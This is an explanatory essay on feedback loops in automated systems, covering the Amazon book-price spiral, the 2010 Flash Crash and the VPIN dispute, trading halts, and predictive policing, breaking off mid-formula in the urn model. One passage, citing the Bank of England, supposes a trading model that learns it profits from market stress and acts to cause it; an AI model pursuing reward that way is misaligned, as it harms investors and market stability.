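# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems: how errors and strengths compound, and how to see it early

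## How feedback amplifies a small change, and what a straight-line forecast misses

A feedback loop exists when a system's output affects its later input. Many deployed AI systems are part of such loops. A program that ranks videos influences what people watch, and their viewing history then shapes the next ranking. A bank's model picks who gets a loan, and the bank later sees repayment records only for those people. If each pass through the loop enlarges a change, a small error or advantage can become large much sooner than recent trends suggest.

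The arithmetic of this amplification is simple and doesn't depend on how sophisticated the system is. In 2011, two crude pricing programs on Amazon provided an unusually clear example.

### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In April 2011 a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The head of the laboratory, Michael Eisen, tracked the prices and described the pattern in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The cycle repeated daily, each time from a higher price, and on 18 April the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93.

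Each rule makes sense if the rival's price doesn't depend on the seller's own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to offer it for slightly less than anyone else. Bordeebook's rule is odder. Eisen guessed that the seller had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more to make a profit. It had more than 125,000 customer ratings in the past year and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a seller with that record. But each program set its price in response to the other's, and neither had what Eisen called a sanity check on its results.

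### The vocabulary, and two formulas

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a control-engineering textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. The booksellers fit this definition well. Systems connected in a cycle form a closed loop, and breaking the cycle at any point opens it. If profnath's owner had typed in a price by hand and left it there, the loop would have been open, and bordeebook's price would have stayed 27% above profnath's indefinitely.

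When an AI system makes decisions about people, its output can feed back into the system in several ways. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops into five types by the part of the process that the decision affects, and lending has examples of all five. A refusal may discourage similar people from applying, which changes who applies. A loan may change the borrower's actual creditworthiness, or only their credit score. A high interest rate, set because the model predicted a default, makes default more likely. The bank gets repayment data only from the people it lent to, so its decisions select the data that the next version of the model learns from. Several of these loops can run at once, which is one reason real cases are harder to interpret than the booksellers'.

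A reinforcing loop pushes a change further in the same direction. A balancing loop works against the change, as a thermostat does when it shuts off the heating in a warm room. The older names, positive and negative feedback, are confusing because people hear them as praise and blame. Pagan and colleagues point to a published paper that calls a loop "negative" because it drives former prisoners back into crime, though engineers would call that loop positive.

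Two numbers describe how a reinforcing loop behaves. The gain, g, is the factor by which one round of the loop multiplies a change. The round time, T, is how long one round takes. Nuclear engineers work with the same idea under another name: the textbook chapter *Neutron multiplication factor* defines that factor as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Below 1 the chain reaction dies down, above 1 it grows, and at exactly 1 it keeps itself going. If d₀ is the size of a change at the start, then after n rounds it is

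dₙ = d₀ × gⁿ

and when g is above 1, the time the change takes to double is

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For the book, one round consists of both sellers' moves, so the gain is the product of the two multipliers: 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Each round took a day, so the price grew by about 27% a day and doubled every 2.9 days. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports that the more expensive copy was listed at $2,198,177.95 on the day of the discovery. Multiplying that price by the gain ten times, once for each day, gives a figure within about $40 of the peak. There was no surge in demand and no bidder, and the loop accounts for essentially the whole rise over those ten days.

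Small differences in gain have large effects. Since profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook above roughly 0.17% would have sent the price upward. A markup of 10% instead of 27% would have lengthened the doubling time to 7.4 days. In *places to intervene in a system*, published by Nonprofit Quarterly, the systems analyst Donella Meadows argued that adjusting the numbers in a system rarely changes how it behaves. Bordeebook's markup fits the exception she made for numbers that control the gain of reinforcing loops, such as interest rates and birth rates.

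Round time matters as much and is easier to overlook. The booksellers' programs were slow. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) cites Amazon documentation that allowed sellers to change a price every 20 minutes. With a full round every 20 minutes and the same multipliers, the price would have doubled about once an hour, rising as much overnight as it would have in more than a month at the original pace.

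### What the straight line misses

Nobody recorded the price at which the spiral began. If it was $134.97, the price to which bordeebook returned afterward, a gain of 1.268 would bring the price to its peak after about 51 rounds, which would put the start in late February. This estimate is not very sensitive to the starting price. Had the price begun at $35.54, the cheapest used copy, the same peak would have come less than six days later.

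By day 14, the listing's price has risen from $134.97 to about $3,770, an average of about $260 a day. A linear extrapolation, which adds the same amount per day as in the recent past, gives about $13,000 for day 50. Although that line passes exactly through both of the prices used to draw it, the pricing rule gives about $20 million for day 50, roughly 1,500 times the forecast.

A straight-line forecast fails because it adds a fixed amount, while the pricing rule adds a percentage. The difference in dollars stays small for a long time. On day 25, halfway to the forecast date, the book would have cost about $51,500, around a quarter of 1% of its price on day 50. Half of the entire rise happens in the last three days. People tend to forecast in straight lines even when they can see that growth is compounding, and with growth like this, the resulting error becomes large late and suddenly.

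A forecast using the correct growth rule would also have failed. Someone who had worked out the rule by 18 April and projected it 30 days ahead would have predicted a price near $30 billion. On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Neither the sellers nor Amazon answered questions for CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011), so it is not known who stepped in or why they did so that day.

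The reset lowered the price but may not have removed the loop. Kent Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book back at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN saw a new copy at $976.98 two days later. One round a day at the old multipliers would have given about $350 and then $560, so something in at least one seller's pricing had probably changed. By 26 April, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath was no longer competing. Bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while another large seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

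The danger was visible from the first day in the two multipliers. As Eisen put it, the spiral needed only two sellers whose factors multiplied to more than 1, and theirs did so at $135 just as at $23 million. The price was a far worse guide. After five rounds from the assumed start, the book would have cost about $443, which would alarm nobody who buys academic books. The danger was harder for the sellers to see because each had written only one of the two multipliers. But the other could be worked out from the public listings, and Eisen recovered both by watching them for a few days.

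Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only such spiral. Chen and colleagues later tracked 1,641 best-selling products on Amazon and identified 543 sellers who were very likely using pricing algorithms. The lowest price moved significantly more where these sellers were active. The findings suggest that linked pricing programs were common by 2015 and that prices were less steady around them, but they aren't evidence of runaway growth, which is unlikely to show up among best-sellers with many competing offers. The study also describes a price-matching tool of Amazon's own that could not have taken part in a spiral because it matched the lowest offer once and then stopped, even if the competitor changed its price again.

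### When each round is smaller than the last

A loop with a gain below 1 doesn't run away, but it can still enlarge a push a great deal. Change the booksellers' rules a little. Suppose that profnath simply matched bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged $50 plus half of profnath's price. The gain is now 0.5, and from any starting point the two prices settle at $100. If bordeebook raises its fixed $50 by $1, the first round adds $1 to the price, the next adds 50 cents, the next 25 cents. The additions shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum:

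1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

At a gain of 0.5 the sum is 2, so the extra dollar raises the price by $2 in the end. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. With a gain of 0.99 the same fixed $50 would lead to a price of $5,000. (The extra dollar in this example stays in place. A push that lasts for one round fades away, but its leftovers, added up over all later rounds, come to the same multiple.)

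Reactor operators rely on this formula. A shut-down reactor still contains a source of neutrons, and each neutron sets off a dwindling chain of others. The US Department of Energy (DOE), in *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, works through an example with a source of 1,000 neutrons per second. With a multiplication factor of 0.6, the total level is 2,500 per second. With a factor of 0.986, the same source produces a level of 71,400, even though the reaction still can't sustain itself.

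The neutron source is an outside driver, a cause of growth that does not come from the loop. It is hard to tell an outside driver from a strong loop by looking at the total alone. A level of 71,400 neutrons per second could come from 1,000 source neutrons and a factor of 0.986, or from 28,560 source neutrons and a factor of 0.6. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the source separately, or holding it steady and observing what the level does. The same problem arises wherever investment, new users or extra machines enter a system whose output also feeds back into it.

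A gain close to 1 is hard to measure but important to get right. After ten rounds, a gain of 0.99 leaves about 90% of a disturbance, while a gain of 1.01 increases it to about 110%. The two are easy to confuse in noisy data, even though the first disturbance eventually dies out and the second keeps growing unless something else limits it. Recovery also slows as the gain approaches 1 from below. Half of a disturbance is gone after one round at a gain of 0.5, after about 7 rounds at 0.9 and after about 69 at 0.99. Some statistical warning signs try to detect this slowing.

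### Three shapes of growth

A gain above 1 means that a disturbance grows. It leaves open whether the growth itself speeds up, and much of the argument about compounding in AI turns on that second question. One equation separates the possibilities:

dx/dt = c · xᵖ

The left side is how fast the quantity x is growing at a given moment. On the right, c is a positive constant, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, c · xᵖ⁻¹. If p is below 1, that rate falls as x grows. If p equals 1, it stays constant, which is exponential growth in the strict sense. If p is above 1, it rises.

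Epidemiologists use the equation to describe outbreaks. *GrowthPredict*, a primer on forecasting with such models, lets p run from 0, which is straight-line growth, to 1. It gives Ebola as a disease where one should expect a value in between, since it spreads by close contact and each patient has only so many contacts. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, a study of COVID-19 deaths, gives the solution for any exponent other than 1, where x₀ is the starting size:

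x(t) = [x₀¹⁻ᵖ + (1 − p) · c · t]^(1/(1 − p))

That study rules out exponents above 1 because they make the quantity infinite at a finite date, which no real quantity can be. An exponent above 1 can therefore describe growth only until some limit takes hold, but the quantity can grow a good deal before then.

The table shows calculated growth for four exponents. Each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% per unit of time.

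| Time | p = 0 (straight line) | p = 0.5 (rate falls) | p = 1 (rate constant) | p = 1.5 (rate rises) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 2.50 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 2.90 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |

At time 5 the four columns are close enough that a modest measurement error would hide which is which. By time 19 they are far apart, and at time 20 the last column has no finite value. Comparing successive doubling times distinguishes them sooner than comparing raw sizes. With p at 0.5 the first doubling takes 8.3 units of time and the second 11.7, with p at 1 both take 6.9, and with p at 1.5 the first takes 5.9 and the second 4.1. The difference is also visible on a chart with a logarithmic scale. *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, another paper on epidemic forecasting, explains that exponential growth makes a straight line on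 such a chart. Slower growth bends downward, and growth with a rising rate bends upward.

The gain measures whether a small difference grows, while the exponent p determines whether the growth rate itself rises. The gain is above 1 in each of the table's last three columns, so a slightly higher start produces a gap that widens over time. The growth rate rises only in the last column. The book belongs with p = 1. Although its final price looked frightening, it grew by the same daily factor at $20 million as at $2 million, and Eisen saw the pattern hold without exception for a week.

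A rising growth rate also does not prove that the exponent is above 1. If a third seller with a larger markup had joined the contest in its second week, the price would have started climbing faster for a reason outside the original loop. The term "self-sustaining acceleration" is best reserved for cases where the growth rate rises without any increase in outside inputs. Showing this requires a record of the inputs as well as the result.

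### Where a reinforcing loop comes to rest

Growth meets limits. Saturation is the slowing that sets in as a quantity nears one, whether the limit is capital, users, data or computing power. The usual way to write it multiplies the growth equation by a factor that shrinks to zero at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = c · xᵖ · (1 − x/K)

While x is far below K, the extra factor is close to 1 and growth looks unlimited, so the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* fits this equation to case counts and warns that the predicted final size is sensitive to small variations in the exponent.

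The book's price had no such ceiling, because it could rise without anyone buying the book, but the sellers could easily have added one. Victor Rosenman, whose company sold pricing software to Amazon merchants, told CNN that sellers could set upper and lower limits on what their programs charge, and he called the omission "a very basic mistake". An upper limit of $1,000 in bordeebook's program would not have weakened the feedback below that price, but it would have ended the spiral from $134.97 in the ninth round. Bordeebook would then have stayed at $1,000 and profnath at $998.30.

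Pagan and colleagues note that saturation can hold a reinforcing loop at a stable point, although people associate such loops with instability, and that designers of signal amplifiers use reinforcing feedback on purpose. They add that reinforcing feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, those whose response stays proportional to the push at every size. But even a linear loop runs away only if its gain is above 1. With a gain of 0.9, it enlarges a push tenfold and stops there.

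The same formulas apply to improvements as well as errors. If a software tool helps its makers improve it, and every 1% improvement leads to a further 0.5% in the next version, an initial 1% gain in quality eventually grows to 2%. If every 1% leads to a further 0.9%, the initial gain grows to 10%. Feedback can also shrink an error. In one simulation of a recommendation system, Pagan and colleagues began with records that systematically understated one group's interest in a video. Each new recommendation added accurate data about what those users clicked on, and over 50,000 steps the understatement almost disappeared.

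However, a stable point can be a bad one. In another of their simulations, 1,000 users belonged to two groups, of 496 and 504, and the second group was on average less interested in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left. A newcomer replaced each of them, and the larger a group's share of the platform, the more likely the newcomer was to come from it. After 10,000 steps, the second group had fallen from 504 members to 89, and it stayed at that size. Pagan and colleagues hesitate to call this loop reinforcing because the second group wasn't underrepresented at the start, so the loop had no such bias to amplify. The decline stopped before reaching zero because the remaining members were interested in the item and kept getting recommendations.

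## The Flash Crash of May 2010: trading programs that reacted to one another

The booksellers' programs took a day for each round, so people had weeks to notice the spiral. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States reacted to one another within fractions of a second. The price of a contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, fell by more than 5% in under five minutes and regained nearly all of it within half an hour. The standard account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees shares.

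### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Traders had been nervous since the morning, largely because of worsening economic news from Europe, according to CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) in *Crash Cart*. The strain was visible in trading of the E-Mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, or about $55,000 that day. Early in the day, nearly $6 billion in orders to buy E-Minis were waiting on the exchange. Traders call this stock of waiting orders the market's depth. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, before the crash began, it had fallen by more than half, to $2.65 billion.

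At 2:32 a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, identifies the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The firm used a program set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. According to the CFTC and SEC, the firm had sold a position of this size once before, partly by hand and with attention to price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the whole order took about 20 minutes.

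High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, were among the first to buy. By 2:41 they held a net total of about 3,300 contracts. They then also sold about 2,000 contracts in the next few minutes, and the price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

At 2:45, too few long-term buyers remained, and the high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price dropped a further 1.7%. Buy orders fell to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

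At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic does this when a chain of pending orders would otherwise move the price outside a set range, which was then six index points in either direction. During the pause traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Trading reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. The price steadied and soon began to climb.

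Individual shares had no such pause. Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price gaps between markets, had spread the selling to them by buying cheap E-Minis and selling the matching shares. Falling prices then triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a chosen level. For some of these orders, the only bids available were "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers had posted far below any realistic price. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, notes that individual shares kept falling while the E-Mini was already rising, with Accenture, a consulting firm, trading at one cent at 2:47:54. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 the E-Mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

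### How selling raised volume, and volume raised selling

The sell program's rule created a loop that repeated about once a minute. The program sold contracts, mostly to traders who didn't want to keep them. Those traders resold them, often to one another, and every resale counted as volume. This raised the next volume figure, and because the program sold 9% of volume, it then sold more.

By a rough calculation, the link to volume made the program sell about five times as fast as it would have at the previous days' pace. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 *Journal of Finance* study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, drew on the exchange's record of every E-Mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. On the three days before the crash, an average of about 2.4 million contracts changed hands per 405-minute session. At that pace, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute under its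 9% rule, and the order would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. Between 2:32 and the pause, it sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,600 a minute. The loop did not cause all of that increase, because news from Europe, an outside driver, had already made trading heavy that day.

The volume loop can run away by itself only if its gain is above 1. Suppose that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in all, counting the sale itself. One round then multiplies a change in the program's selling by 0.09 × m, so the gain is above 1 only if m is above about 11. If m is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the loop multiplies an initial push by 1.8. If m is 10, the gain is 0.9 and the loop multiplies the push by 10. The trading records don't show which trades caused which others, so nobody can read m directly from them. But in the last seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders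 were trading about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, so a rapid rise in m is at least plausible.

A rule based on volume is sensible in an ordinary market because heavy trading usually means that many people are willing to buy, so a large seller can sell faster without moving the price. On 6 May, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The public data feed didn't identify the traders, so a program that used only the volume figure couldn't distinguish new buyers from repeated resales. The feed did show the orders waiting at the ten price steps nearest the last trade, which measured more directly how much the market could absorb.

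Volume and depth still move in opposite directions under stress. On 7 April 2025, during the turmoil over new US tariffs, E-Mini volume was more than 99% above its first-quarter average, while depth was 68% lower than the week before, according to CME Group's *Reassessing Liquidity Beyond Order Book Depth*. The 2010 crash did not repeat itself, however, and CME Group argues that depth alone can also mislead because it doesn't measure how far a trade of a given size moves the price.

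A second, much faster loop ran through the price itself. As the price fell, traders who were holding contracts sold them to limit their losses, and potential buyers withdrew, which pushed the price down again. The five-second pause acted mainly on this loop. It could have removed only about a twelfth of a minute's trading from the sell program's volume figure, but it stopped the rapid reselling completely and gave buyers time to return. The sell program kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts, more than half the order, in the minutes after the pause, while the price was rising.

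None of this depended on machine learning. The sell program followed a fixed rule that fits in one sentence, and the published accounts describe the other programs as reacting to prices and holdings in fairly simple ways. But learned systems can have the same problem. The sell program treated trading volume as information about the outside world, when volume partly reflected its own sales and other programs' reactions to them. A model trained on ordinary days could learn the same link between volume and willing buyers, and nobody would have written it down where a colleague could question it.

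### What the high-frequency traders did and did not cause

In the first days after the crash, many people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested a version of that accusation by asking whether these traders behaved differently during the crash. They picked out accounts that traded a great deal from 3 to 5 May while holding little at any time. They labelled the 16 most active "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, around 190, "Market Makers". They deliberately ignored what the accounts did on 6 May when classifying them.

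The study then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell in the seconds when it fell, and this pattern was the same during the crash as on the three days before. The slower market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers were offering about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. These two groups would have had to take on several times their usual risk to absorb that surplus. Other traders bought most of it and probably sold shares to offset their purchases, which moved the selling pressure into the stock market.

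These results show that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash by changing their behaviour, but not that their ordinary behaviour was harmless. Shortly before the pause, this group sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as the price fell sharply. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The published paper is more cautious and notes that holdings and prices determine each other, so the comparison can't establish cause. The most active programs behaved on 6 May much as they had on 5 May, so checking each program for unusual behaviour might have found nothing. The selling pressure had grown relative to what the other participants could hold.

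The role of the large order is also disputed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund's program never submitted orders for immediate execution and only posted offers for others to accept, which would have put much less pressure on prices than the official account implies. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute at once at the best available price. They also argued that the usual link between the E-Mini and the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 may have broken down, so that buyers in one market no longer supported prices in the other.

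In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-Mini sell orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have made sellers look more numerous than they were, but they don't explain why prices fell so fast at 2:45. Chilton's conclusion that there was "no one culprit" has held up well. The large sell order described above was unusually big, but the market had already lost more than half its depth when the order reached it. Selling under that order continued while prices recovered, which suggests that it wasn't enough to cause the crash by itself.

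### VPIN, an alarm that may have measured the wrong thing

Three finance researchers, David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara, proposed an indicator that they believed would have given warning of the crash, called VPIN, for volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. It is based on the idea that market makers lose money when buying or selling is persistently one-sided, because the traders on the other side may know something they don't. If the losses mount, market makers withdraw. A measure of one-sidedness might therefore rise before the buyers disappear.

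The calculation has four steps in its original form, which Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, set out in detail:

1. Divide trading into one-minute bars. If the price at the end of a minute is higher than at the end of the previous one, count all of that minute's volume as buying, and if it is lower, as selling. If the price is unchanged, use the label of the minute before.
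2. Put the trades, in order, into buckets of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. A bucket fills quickly when trading is heavy and slowly when it is light.
3. For each bucket, take the difference between buying and selling, ignore the sign, and divide by the size of the bucket.
4. Average the result over the last 50 buckets.

In symbols, with V_B and V_S for the buying and selling volume in a bucket of size V:

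VPIN = average over 50 buckets of |V_B − V_S| / V

The result ranges from 0, when trading is perfectly balanced, to 1, when it is all on one side. Easley and his co-authors reported that VPIN had reached its highest level in the E-Mini's history by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May, two minutes before the crash began by the official timeline. López de Prado told the press that the measure could have shown a high probability of such an event two hours in advance, according to remarks collected in Andersen and Bondarenko's *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*.

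Andersen and Bondarenko rebuilt VPIN from E-Mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. They confirmed that it rose on 6 May, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash. But it had exceeded 0.53 on 26 (4.3%) of the earlier days in their data, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off about once a month. VPIN reached a record on 6 May, but only after the crash had subsided.

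Their deeper objection is to the one-minute bars. All the volume in a minute gets a single label, so when trading speeds up, fewer labels go into each bucket and buying and selling have less chance to cancel out. They illustrate this with a bucket of 1,000 contracts and a fixed sequence of trades. At the original speed, the imbalance is 0. When the same trades arrive two, three, four, five or six times as fast, the imbalance is 0.40, 0, 0.60, 0.80 or 1, respectively.

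They also worked out what the measure would show if every minute's label were the toss of a fair coin and every minute had equal volume. With Q minutes in a bucket, where Q is 2q or 2q + 1, the expected imbalance is

F(Q) = (2q)! / (2²^q · q! · q!)

where 2²^q means 2 raised to the power 2q. At the trading pace of early May 2010 a bucket took about seven minutes to fill, which gives 0.31. If it fills in two minutes the expected value is 0.5, and if it fills within one minute it is 1. A surge in trading therefore raises VPIN even when buyers and sellers are evenly matched.

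Andersen and Bondarenko replaced the one-minute bars with blocks of equal volume to separate one-sidedness from speed. The new version of VPIN still rose before the crash but did not reach extreme values around it. Over the full sample, it was high when price swings were small, the opposite of what a warning signal should do. They also found that the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, predicted short-term price swings far better than the original VPIN.

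Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) rejected all this in a reply also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They said their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they had not drawn. By then they favoured a different way of classifying trades, which divides each bar's volume between buying and selling instead of giving it a single label. In a 2014 rejoinder, Easley and colleagues added that independent research, and even some of the critics' own results, supported VPIN.

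The complaint about method has some merit against the early tests, but Andersen and Bondarenko also tested the newer version, which had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days, 8.1% of the total. The critics therefore have the better evidence on whether VPIN reached a record high before the crash. It is harder to tell whether VPIN adds anything to simpler measures because, as the critics concede, a surge in trading may itself be a sign of one-sided orders. But if most of the signal is trading speed, VPIN shares a weakness with the sell program, which also depended on a volume figure that reselling could inflate.

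### Trading halts

López de Prado thought VPIN would work better than a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading after a large price move, because a breaker acts when "the infection is already widespread". Breakers do act late, but on 6 May a late halt was still enough. A halt can interrupt the feedback between programs without anyone having to predict the crash or know which program is at fault.

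US regulators extended the idea to single shares within weeks. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes a pilot scheme that the SEC set up in June 2010 with the brokerage industry's self-regulator. The scheme paused trading in a share for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. A system called limit up-limit down, which replaced it from 2013, sets a moving band around each share's recent average price and blocks trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate circuit breakers pause the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13% in a day, and close it for the day at 20%.

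Halts can also disrupt pricing. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. With some of those shares paused, dealers struggled to work out what the funds were worth, and several funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

A halt also can't remove an outside cause of a fall. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee said that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were moving the market. Their concern proved right in March 2020, even though the pauses were much longer. On 16 March, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, but the S&P 500 still closed about 12% down because sellers still had a reason to sell when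 trading resumed.

### Official views of AI-based trading

Financial authorities have since asked whether learned models could strengthen such loops or make many firms act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), described two ways this could happen. If many firms rely on the same few models or data sources, they may take similar positions and all sell at once when conditions change. The second way has no counterpart in the 2010 programs. A trading model that learns from its profits might learn that it earns more during market stress, and then act in ways that make stress more likely, even though nobody intended this.

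The first route is better supported than the second, since the 2010 crash showed how prices can fall when too many programs try to reduce their holdings in the same minute. Models that firms train separately could still differ enough to take opposite sides of a trade, which would dampen a fall. Which effect is larger depends on how similar the models in use are, which supervisors know little about. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most efforts to monitor AI in finance were at an early stage and were held back by gaps in the data. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests based on an AI-driven market shock.

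## Predictive policing: a model retrained on the records its own patrols produce

Software that forecasts crime can help produce the data it learns from, much as one program in the Flash Crash based its sales on trading volume that its own sales had partly produced. In policing, the loop runs over months instead of minutes. The software estimates from past records where crime is likely, commanders send patrols there, and officers record the offences they find. Those records become data for the next forecast. An offence that nobody reports and no officer sees leaves no record, so a district with few patrols can look safer than it is.

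The best-studied product is PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other US cities used. Its published algorithm comes from earthquake science. Each recorded crime raises the expected rate of further crimes nearby for a while, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. For one square on the map, the predicted rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k · ω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over past crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. The number k is how many further crimes the model expects each one to set off, and ω is how quickly that effect fades. PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. But the formula gives a crime that a patrol happened to find the same weight as one that a resident reported.

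### Drug arrests in Oakland

Measuring how far police records stray from actual crime requires an estimate of crime that doesn't come from the police. Kristian Lum and William Isaac produced one for drug use in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a 2011 national survey of drug use to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated use was fairly even across the city and mostly followed population density. But drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two clusters of neighbourhoods with largely non-white and low-income populations, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

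Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it flagged. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The algorithm reproduced the imbalance in the records, with no feedback loop involved yet.

A second simulation added the feedback loop. Each day it raised the number of crimes recorded in every flagged square by 20%, to represent officers finding more crime where they spend more time, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates in flagged squares and elsewhere then grew steadily and became wider than it was without the extra crimes. But the 20% is an assumption, and the design limits the loop. The underlying crimes came from a fixed historical file, so a square flagged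 every day ends up with at most 1.2 times its original records. The simulation is therefore better evidence that feedback widens the gap than that the gap would grow without limit.

One objection to the study is that people don't necessarily commit drug offences where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the research group behind the study, replies that roughly 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates, because the extra offences police find in flagged squares would distort even a representative set of records. The second point is right, but the conclusion that arrest records misrepresent where people use drugs does depend on the estimates.

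### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls, which makes it possible to work out where the loop ends up. A city has two districts, A and B, and one officer. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every morning somebody draws a ball at random, sends the officer to that colour's district and puts the ball back, so on average each district gets patrols in proportion to its balls. If the officer finds a crime, one more ball of the same colour goes in.

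Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first find is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so A gets two-thirds of the visits and has a two-thirds chance of the next find. After ten finds, every possible split, from 11 to 1 for A to 11 to 1 for B, is equally likely, so the chance of an even split is only 1 in 11. As balls accumulate, each new one changes the proportions less, and the split settles close to where it already is. There is a 50% chance that one of these two identical districts permanently ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

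With a larger starting record, chance matters less and the final split stays closer to the initial one. The final share follows a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. In the Oakland data, the two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates had been identical, the first area's share of patrols would nearly always have settled between 59% and 65%, close to the 62% it started with. New finds arrive in the same proportion as the old records, so the gain on a lead is exactly 1, and the first area's share would tend neither to grow nor to return to half.

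Now let the officer find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is for B is

0.11 · n_B / (0.10 · n_A + 0.11 · n_B)

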